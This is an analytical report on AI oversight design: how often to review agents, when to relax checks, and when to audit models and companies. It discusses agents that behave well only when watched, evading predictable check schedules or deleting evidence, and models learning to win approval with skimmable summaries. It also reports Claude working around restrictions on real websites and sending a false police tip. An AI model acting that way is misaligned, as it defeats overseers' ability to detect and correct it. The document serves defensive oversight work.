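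These results come from a model, not from measurements of people. Turan acknowledges that the rise and fall follow directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. About two-thirds of the actions in Turan's model needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. The model supports setting some limit on prompts, but it can't be used to choose the number.

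### One reviewer and 20,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 20,000 actions a day, and its one reviewer can do 40 careful reviews in eight hours. This allows one review per 500 actions, which is less frequent than the earlier formula recommended. Each review lasts 12 minutes, or about 1.4 seconds per action, so the reviewer has to rely on results, summaries and samples.

Forty reviews a day is an assumption, and it may be too high. In the study by Felder and colleagues, reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes with existing tools and 18 minutes with a tool designed for closer review, including the time the agent spent on revisions. At 18 minutes each, only 26 reviews would fit into the day.

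If the number of agents doubles, the company can review each agent half as often, hire a second reviewer, or ask the first one to work twice as fast. The table uses the figures from the earlier example, with one error per thousand actions and a loss of $0.40 for every action after an error until someone finds it.

| Actions a day | Reviews a day | Actions per review | Errors caught at each review | Expected loss from each day's errors |
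|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40 | 500 | 50% | $6,000 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 50% | $24,000 |
| 40,000 | 80, by two reviewers | 500 | 50% | $12,000 |
| 40,000 | 80, by one hurried reviewer | 500 | 20% | $36,000 |

With the same 40 reviews, the loss quadruples, because there are twice as many errors and each lasts twice as long. The real loss would probably be higher, since the reviewer has 1,000 actions to examine in 12 minutes and may catch fewer than half the errors. Doing 80 hurried reviews is better than doing 40 careful ones only if the catch rate stays above about 29%.

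Approval gates also take up the reviewer's time. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the reviewer gets 160 approval requests a day. At two minutes each, they take more than five hours. Once the number of agents doubles, they take almost 11 hours, and the company has to add reviewers, gate fewer actions or let software decide some of the requests.

Agents are easier to add than reviewers. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed usually runs three or four sessions at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the reviewer overload that can result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. An owner can calculate the number of actions per reviewer in advance and use it as an early warning.

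### Losing the skill to review

Hiring more reviewers may not be enough if reviewing makes people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over the routine work, people get less practice at it and know less about the current state of the task, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need that practice and knowledge.

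Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train models on approvals from tired reviewers, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval without close reading.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly reviewers lose skill. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the argument better supports measuring reviewers' performance than predicting its decline.

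They recommend grouping related actions into one review, giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar test, in which software blocks the planted action before it can have any effect. If reviewers approve everything automatically, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy allows.

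Planted errors give an owner a direct estimate of q, which an approval rate can't provide, but the estimate takes time to become precise. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results for other purposes.

### Automated reviewers

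An automated reviewer can check all 20,000 actions without tiring, and its capacity can grow with the number of agents. It should usually be able to block an action by itself. In the experiment with 18 simulated actions, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, who then approved 46% of them on average.

The main risk of using a model as the reviewer is that it may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent misreads an ambiguous request as permission to delete old records. A reviewer based on the same model may misread it the same way and approve the deletion. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of wrong actions will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Using a model from another developer might help, but models trained on similar material could still make similar mistakes.

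A reviewer that works from different evidence is more likely to have different blind spots. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to create each new file, without relying on the agent's account. When used as a gate, the monitor reduced one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. It can trace the auditor's file to the raw invoices even if the agent describes the file as a summary, but it can't judge effects that its records don't cover.

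People can then spend their time on the cases that software refers to them and on testing the software. Spot checks of individual actions are a poor test because wrong actions are rare. If 20 of the 20,000 daily actions are wrong and the classifier misses 17% of them, it misses about three a day. A person who checks 40 actions a day at random would see one of these roughly every five months, and might not recognise it. Planting wrong actions would test the classifier much faster.

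## Lengthening the interval as an agent builds a record

An owner could review an agent closely at first and less often as good results accumulate. Many people do this informally. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, approve fewer individual actions than beginners do. Utah is testing a formal version with AI systems that prescribe medicine, and it measures their progress by the number of patients and prescriptions instead of by months.

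### Utah's prescribing pilots

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the system chooses from a set of preapproved topical treatments.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. This stage covers 500 patients, roughly the next 500 according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so it would end at about the 600th patient. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

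The state requires more than a set number of cases. For pilots of this kind, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move on only if the system and the physicians have agreed at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and the system has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that must prevent it from prescribing. For the last stage, the state describes monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions, while press accounts describe a weekly sample.

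An earlier pilot uses larger numbers. In October 2025, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the original schedule.

| Type of review | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals, original terms) |
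|---|---|---|
| Every decision, before it takes effect | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Every decision, afterwards | About 500 more patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| A sample, afterwards | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state says that pilots begin under supervision and "move out of it on evidence, not on schedule". If fewer than 100 patients enrol with Nolla during the year, physicians will approve every prescription until the pilot ends. A rule that relaxed the reviews after three months would do so whether a system had 10 patients or 10,000.

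In April 2026, about six months after signing, Doctronic was still in its first phase. That month, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it leaves open how much evidence would justify moving to the later ones.

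### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in each case with probability p, and the cases are similar and independent. The chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the limit is roughly

p = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent has had no failures in 100 cases, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%. With none in 500, the limit is about 0.6%. An agent that failed in 3% of cases would get through 100 without a failure only about one time in twenty.

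Utah allows some disagreement between the system and the physicians. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed in 4 of the first 100 cases, the upper limit on the true disagreement rate would be about 9%. But a disagreement isn't necessarily dangerous, since two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams.

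Missed hard stops are a better measure of safety, but only applicants with a condition that should stop the system provide evidence about them. If 20 of the first 100 applicants had such a condition and the system stopped for all 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

The rule of three also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer catches only a share q of them, the limit becomes 3/(qn). A reviewer who catches half the failures and finds none in 100 cases has shown only that the rate is probably below 6%. If two physicians each independently catch half, together they catch 75% and the limit is 4%. If a reviewer caught only 13.6% of failures, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the limit would be 22%.

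### How much freedom a record earns

The earlier formulas convert a record into a schedule. The table assumes that a cautious owner uses the upper limit as the error rate and that the owner's record is accurate. The costs are the same as before: $20 per check-in, $0.40 for each action after an error, and $2 for an approval gate at which the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions.

| Actions without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Best check-in interval | Possible loss above which a gate is worthwhile |
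|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 58 actions | $133 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 129 actions | $667 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 316 actions | $4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 actions | $40,000 |

The justified interval grows with the square root of the number of clean actions, so thirty times as many, 3,000 instead of 100, justify an interval only about five and a half times as long. At this level of confidence, it would take 3,000 clean actions to establish the error rate of one in a thousand used in the earlier examples.

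The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic, and most agents with a clean record will have a lower error rate. An owner with evidence from similar agents could reasonably lengthen the interval sooner. But a record of 100 good payments does not by itself justify ending checks on payments of several thousand dollars.

### Why the record says little about rare disasters

Rare failures can easily be missing from an agent's record, as they can from METR's evaluations. An agent that causes a disaster once in 10,000 cases has a 95% chance of handling 500 cases without one. If its owner initially thought it equally likely to be this dangerous or perfectly safe, 500 clean cases should lower the owner's probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to 49%.

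Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. At 100 cases a day, these would take 300 days and about 82 years, respectively. Examining only a sample of cases makes the wait longer, because an unexamined case counts towards the total only if a failure would come to light in some other way.

Utah deals with this problem mainly by limiting what the systems may do. Nolla's system can't prescribe pills, which rules out isotretinoin, a strong oral acne drug. It must also turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. No prescribing pilot so far has included controlled substances. The state says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

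Once an agent has issued 500 refunds correctly, a company can let it issue more without approval while capping each one at $50. The cap limits the damage from a kind of mistake that may not have appeared in the first 500.

### Dodge's sampling plan for factories

Manufacturers faced a similar choice between inspecting everything and trusting a good record. In 1943, Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting goods as they come off a production line:

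1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
3. After finding a defect, return to inspecting every item.

If each item has probability p of being defective, full inspection lasts for an average of (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ)/(p(1 − p)ⁱ) items, and sampling then lasts for an average of 1/(fp). Over the long run, the average fraction inspected is

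f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

Suppose a factory samples 5% of items after 100 good ones in a row, and 1% of its items are defective. A period of full inspection lasts about 173 items, and a period of sampling lasts 2,000, of which the inspector examines 100. The inspector therefore examines 273 of every 2,173 items, or 12.6%.

| Defect rate | Average share inspected | Defective items that get through, per 10,000 made |
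|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 9 |
| 1% | 12.6% | 87 |
| 2% | 28% | 143 |
| 5% | 90% | 51 |

The plan adjusts the amount of inspection to the line's quality without anyone having to know the defect rate. A line with 5% defects rarely produces 100 good items in a row, so it stays under nearly full inspection and lets fewer defects through than a line with 1%. With these settings, an average of at most about 1.5% of items get through with a defect, whatever the defect rate, provided the rate is steady and the inspector catches every defect in the items examined.

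The plan's weakness is its response to a sudden change. While the inspector samples one item in twenty, an average of 19 defective items get through before the inspector finds one. The average is 19 whether defects are common or rare, because a higher defect rate only makes those items arrive sooner. If the inspector recognises only half the defects, the average rises to 39. An owner can accept 19 clumsy replies to customers, but 19 mistaken transfers of $100,000 each would cost $1.9 million.

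Utah has a similar rule for returning to full inspection. A severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure suspends the system's power to prescribe on its own and brings back physician review of every prescription. The company must report such an event within 24 hours. Unlike the trigger in Dodge's plan, this one doesn't depend on the sample, because a patient who has a bad reaction can report it even if no physician reviewed the prescription. But ordinary disagreements don't trigger it, so a gradual decline in quality could continue until the next audit.

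Dodge's plan would be too much work for one reviewer if it covered every kind of action. At the company described earlier, whose agents take 20,000 actions a day, it would require about 1,100 reviews a day at an error rate of 0.1%, and the reviewer can do 40. Applied only to the 160 irreversible actions, it would require about nine reviews a day on average. Those would take 18 minutes, while reviewing all 160 would take more than five hours. The company could use the plan for routine messages, where a few mistakes are tolerable, and keep a gate on every large payment.

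The adaptive monitor that Wang and colleagues tested relaxes gradually, while Dodge's plan relaxes all at once. Gradual lengthening is probably better when the owner doesn't know what value of i to choose, since a poor choice of step size does less damage than moving too early from full inspection to 5%.

### Fixed and random reviews

Dodge's inspector picks items at random. Game theorists explain why this matters with inspection games, models in which an inspector can make only a limited number of checks on someone who may prefer to break the rules. If that person can predict the checks, they can obey the rules when one is due and break them the rest of the time.

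Suppose an inspector checks one action in 50, breaking a rule brings a gain of b, and getting caught brings a penalty of L. If the inspector always checks every fiftieth action, an agent who knows this can break the rule on the other 49 without risk. With the same average number of checks, the inspector could instead give every action a 1-in-50 chance of being checked. Each violation would then carry an expected penalty of L/50, so breaking the rule would lose more than it gains on average whenever L is more than 50 times b.

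A check-in that covers all the work since the last one is harder to evade, because an early violation stays in the record. A predictable schedule still helps an agent that can remove the evidence before the review, so the owner should keep the logs where the agent can't change them.

It isn't clear what a penalty would mean to an AI agent, which can't pay a fine. Developers may retrain or withdraw a model after finding bad behaviour, but whether that prospect deters an agent depends on its goals. Random selection is useful even without deterrence, because checks at a fixed interval can miss one kind of action entirely. If an agent runs its tests after every nine edits, a check of every fiftieth action will always land on a test run.

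But irregular intervals cost more when errors are accidental. If every action has the same small chance of triggering a check-in, the standard deviation of the intervals between check-ins is about equal to their mean. The earlier formula for varying intervals then gives a minimum cost 41% higher than with evenly spaced check-ins.

An owner can get some of the unpredictability at a much lower cost by choosing each gap at random between 158 and 474 actions. This keeps the average at 316 and adds only about 4% to the cost. An agent that knew the rule could still predict that no check-in would come during the first 157 actions after the last one. Occasional surprise checks during that period would remove that certainty.

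### When to restart the count

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the record, so the count should restart when that likeness ends. A new model is the clearest example. It may perform better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well, so the old record can't set an upper limit on its failure rate. (Whether the new model needs a fresh evaluation as a whole is a separate question.)

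When an agent gains a new tool, its owner should restart the count only for actions that the tool makes possible or changes. If an agent with 3,000 good file edits gains access to a payment account, its count for payments starts at zero, but its record on edits is still mostly relevant.

Utah changed Doctronic's terms to deal with new kinds of task. Under the original rule, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Doctronic's list has more than 160 medications, so that averages fewer than two prescriptions each, and a few common drugs might have made up most of the record. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. If none of the 250 goes wrong, the upper limit on the group's failure rate is 1.2%.

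Nolla may soon face the same question, because KSL reports that the company is exploring birth control prescriptions. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence for a drug that carries different risks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also covers only what is in Nolla's proposal, so every party would have to sign a change to the agreement before the company could add the service.

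A record can also become outdated when nobody has knowingly changed anything. For the job-interview agent that Zhang and Esposito studied, a measurement stayed informative for about five weeks. If an agent like that handled ten cases a week, only about 50 cases would be recent enough to count, and the upper limit could never fall much below 6%. The owner would then have to keep reviewing closely or make the system more stable.

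Frequent restarts can keep a company that updates its agent every week from ever finishing the first stage. The company can group updates and release them less often. It can also run the new version on old cases and compare its answers with the reviewed ones, which can reveal some new mistakes before they reach customers. Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch, but its chief medical adviser told KSL that the first 100 live patients were "really critically important". Old cases can't show how a patient would respond to a different treatment or how a new version would handle an unfamiliar request.

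### Whether good behaviour lasts once checks relax

An AI system, unlike an item on a production line, might behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking its work. An agent that behaves well only under review would be just as likely to build a clean record as a trustworthy agent, however many reviews it went through. The record would therefore give the owner no evidence about which kind of agent it was.

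The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) prioritizes research on evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, because such a model may understate its harmful capabilities or conceal misaligned goals. A record that justifies fewer checks should likewise include reviewed cases that the agent could not tell apart from unreviewed ones. Utah's first stage can't provide these on its own, because physicians review every prescription.

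The owner can collect such cases after relaxing the reviews. Suppose full review found one failure per thousand cases, and the owner then examines a random 5% of the next 10,000 without notifying the agent. The chance of finding two or more failures among the 500 cases examined is 9% if the failure rate hasn't changed and 96% if it has risen to 1%. Two failures would therefore be a good reason to return to full review, though at the higher rate about 95 other failures would have gone unexamined by the end of the 10,000 cases. The test requires the owner never to reduce the sample to zero.

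Failures can become more common for ordinary reasons too. People tend to give harder jobs to an agent they trust, so its later cases may not resemble the ones that earned the trust. A company also has an incentive to be more careful when regulators are watching. Utah tries to remove one such incentive by writing its agreements so that a company gains nothing from referring fewer patients to a physician.

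Random sampling can detect a change in how often an agent fails at its usual work, but it is much less likely to reveal an agent that misbehaves only when it gets a rare opportunity, such as access to an unusually large account, because the sample may contain no such opportunity. A gate on such access doesn't depend on the agent's record, so 500 good refunds give the owner no reason to remove it.

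## When to audit a whole model or company

An audit may check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a company's safeguards work as the company claims. The findings go out of date when the model or the company changes, so a count of an agent's actions is rarely the right trigger for a new audit.

Audits also take much longer than other reviews. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, and outside experts who read a company's internal risk reports may need a month, so it isn't practical to run an audit every 316 actions. The usual triggers for an audit are a date, a set amount of growth in the compute used for training, a change to the system, or an incident.

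### Testing a model each time its compute grows

In 2023 and 2024, three leading AI companies adopted rules that tied new safety tests to growth in training compute. More compute generally makes a model more capable, so a model could reach a dangerous level of ability during one large training run before anybody tested it. The rules appeared in frontier safety policies, which describe how a company will look for dangerous abilities and respond to them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve AI developers have published such a policy.

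Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models every three months and "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough", but set no maximum time between tests. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model.

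Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. If a company doubles the compute for a new model and also finds a method that gets the same result with half the compute, effective compute grows fourfold.

The multiples had to fit within a safety margin. Anthropic aimed for tests that would raise a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern. A model that just avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. Google's margin was at least six and its testing interval was also six, so in the worst case a model could reach the dangerous level just as its next test came due.

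A factor of 1.5 leaves little time for testing during a large training run. Suppose a 90-day run uses compute at a steady rate and ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. It reaches four times that model's effective compute on day 23 and six times on day 34, which leaves 11 days for testing. Anthropic later expected testing to take about a month, so the company would have to pause the run or start testing earlier.

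Over a whole year, the limit in months probably mattered more than the multiple of effective compute. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if AI progress doubles in speed. If it grows by a factor of G each year, it takes 12 × (ln m / ln G) months to grow by a factor of m.

| Growth that triggers a test | Company | Time at ninefold growth a year | Time at 81-fold growth a year |
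|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4x | Anthropic | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6x | Google DeepMind | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

At either growth rate, a three-month limit is reached before a fourfold or sixfold increase. For Anthropic's compute trigger to come first, effective compute would have to grow more than 256-fold in a year, so the trigger was mainly useful during single large training runs, when growth is much faster than the yearly average.

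### Why effective compute was hard to use

Developers know how many operations a training run used, but they have to infer the value of better methods from the model's performance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the older model would have gained from K times the training compute. The result depends on which tasks the company chooses. A model might improve in coding as much as a fourfold increase would predict, but in biology only as much as a twofold increase would, so the weight given to each subject could decide whether a test is due. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

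Effective compute also left out much of what happens after the main training run. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can make a model more capable, but Anthropic had no way to convert them into effective compute. So its 2025 policy, while keeping the fourfold trigger, also required a full assessment after six months' worth of such improvements, "measured in calendar time". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reports the related problem that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before.

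The sixfold safety margin was uncertain too. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one subject area to establish that margin. It couldn't predict the margin with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the added risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

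Deadlines also caused problems. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit and reported that the delay had improved the tests' quality. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing and clarified how to measure the interval. The extension gives testers more time, but it also lets a model change more between tests.

### What the companies require now

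None of the three companies now schedules its main assessments by a multiple of compute.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy schedules reviews mostly by elapsed time. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and the riskier internal ones. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't assess whether the outcome was safe.

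OpenAI uses changes to decide when to assess a model. Its 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, significant agents it uses only internally, and major changes to how an existing model is used, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

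Test results can also prompt action before a scheduled report is due. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

Google DeepMind also times its assessments by changes to the model. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. After later rounds of training, it checks whether the model has materially improved, and it repeats the full assessment before a release only if the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The framework sets no equally firm deadline for assessing a model that stays inside the company, although Google says it manages risk throughout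 development "as appropriate".

These rules cover changes that effective compute missed, such as a new tool or a new group of users. But they depend on words like "significantly" and "material", and each company decides what those words mean. Outsiders couldn't check effective compute either, so the companies gave up little by dropping it. Anthropic's reporting schedule is the easiest rule to check, because anyone can see whether six months have passed without a Risk Report.

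### Government rules and deadlines

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which also contains the throttle for trading firms, requires reviews based on both elapsed time and changes. Article 9 requires firms to assess and validate their trading systems every year. Under Article 11, someone chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it, and larger changes require a deeper review.

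Knight Capital could have benefited from both rules. Annual tests would have given Knight about seven chances to find the fault it introduced into its old trading program in 2005. But they would almost certainly have missed the faulty update, which Knight installed days before the losses. A review of that installation might have revealed that the technician had forgotten a server.

The annual assessment also takes account of activity. Article 10 requires firms to test their systems at twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months, so busier firms face a harder test on the same schedule.

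The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra scrutiny, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Actual operations are easier to count than effective compute, but the threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could reach the same performance two years later with about a ninth of the compute and stay below the threshold.

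The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to be assessed before they go on the market and again after a substantial modification. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

In the United States, six companies have agreed to nearer deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the White House announced in September.

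It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but that doesn't mean the company has been audited. The auditors may also start a month before the standards exist, so they couldn't yet check a company against them. A single deadline doesn't specify how often the auditors should return.

### Records that can't wait for an audit

Even frequent audits are too slow to find individual mistakes. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

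In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An agent working nonstop at 240 actions an hour would take about 350,000 actions in that time.

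A different audit trigger would probably not have helped. Sending the tip didn't require any new training, and an audit every six months could easily have found it later than Anthropic did. A mistake goes unnoticed for three months on average if only six-monthly audits reveal mistakes, compared with half a day if someone reads the records every day.

Software can do most of the reading. In its plans for AI that automates research, Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for problems. Even a daily list of the forms agents had submitted to outside websites could have alerted someone to the false tip within a day.

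A company also can't start an audit in response to an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several ways the company may learn of one, including automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. Reports from users or the press usually come only after the problem has reached someone outside the company.

Reporting deadlines have the same weakness. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report most serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A provider that read its logs every two months could report an incident two and a half months after it happened and still meet that deadline, although the Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

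### Choosing between dates and activity

The best argument for scheduling audits by date is that outsiders can check whether a company has kept to the schedule. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised independent audits at a frequency that an internal advisory group would choose, so nobody outside could tell when one was overdue. Scheduling by date also doesn't depend on a company's own estimate of how much its model has changed. Audits scheduled this way can catch changes that nobody recorded, like the drift that Zhang and Esposito found in an AI job interviewer.

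Auditors also have to arrange staff, access to the model and legal agreements, so they can't easily start whenever a training run reaches some multiple. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the outside review it wants for its Risk Reports. A shared deadline can make any shortage worse, for example if six companies all need an auditor by 31 December.

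Activity triggers keep up with faster development better than annual audits do. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold between annual audits. If the doubling time halved, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold between audits. A company that knows the audit date can also release a risky model the day after and not be audited again for a year.

A combined rule can start an audit at whichever trigger comes first, as in aircraft maintenance. The triggers don't all need a full audit.

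| Trigger | What the auditors examine | What waits for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Six months since the last full audit or model evaluation | The model, a sample of its logs and the company's controls | Nothing, unless they find a problem |
| A fourfold increase in effective compute | The new model's dangerous abilities | Training beyond the safety margin |
| A material change | The parts of the system that the change affects | The change itself |
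| A serious incident | The relevant logs and the safeguards that failed | Further use of the affected feature |

Suppose a company completes a full audit on 1 January, and its effective compute grows steadily at the 81-fold yearly rate. In March it plans to give its agents access to customers' payment accounts, so the auditors first examine the payment controls. In late April, effective compute reaches four times its January level, and the company has to evaluate its newest model. If growth then slows to the ninefold rate, another fourfold increase would take 7.6 months. The six-month limit comes first, so the next full audit is due in late October.

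If the faster growth continued, the company would need about three model evaluations a year. At a month each, they would take up about a quarter of the year, a serious burden but probably manageable for a large developer.

The six-month limit also protects against a company that underreports its compute, because the company's figures can only bring an audit forward, not delay it beyond six months. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, a company that hid a fourfold increase could put off its evaluation from 3.8 months to six, by which time effective compute would have grown ninefold. With only an annual audit, effective compute would have grown 81-fold before the evaluation.

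Ninefold growth would still exceed a sixfold safety margin. At that pace the limit would have to be under five months, and Anthropic's original three months would keep growth to threefold. Tying the limit to a trend that outsiders measure, such as METR's, could adjust it without relying on companies' figures. The time horizon now grows about threefold in six months. If its doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a three-month limit would allow the same growth. This adjustment needs only the doubling time, which is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.
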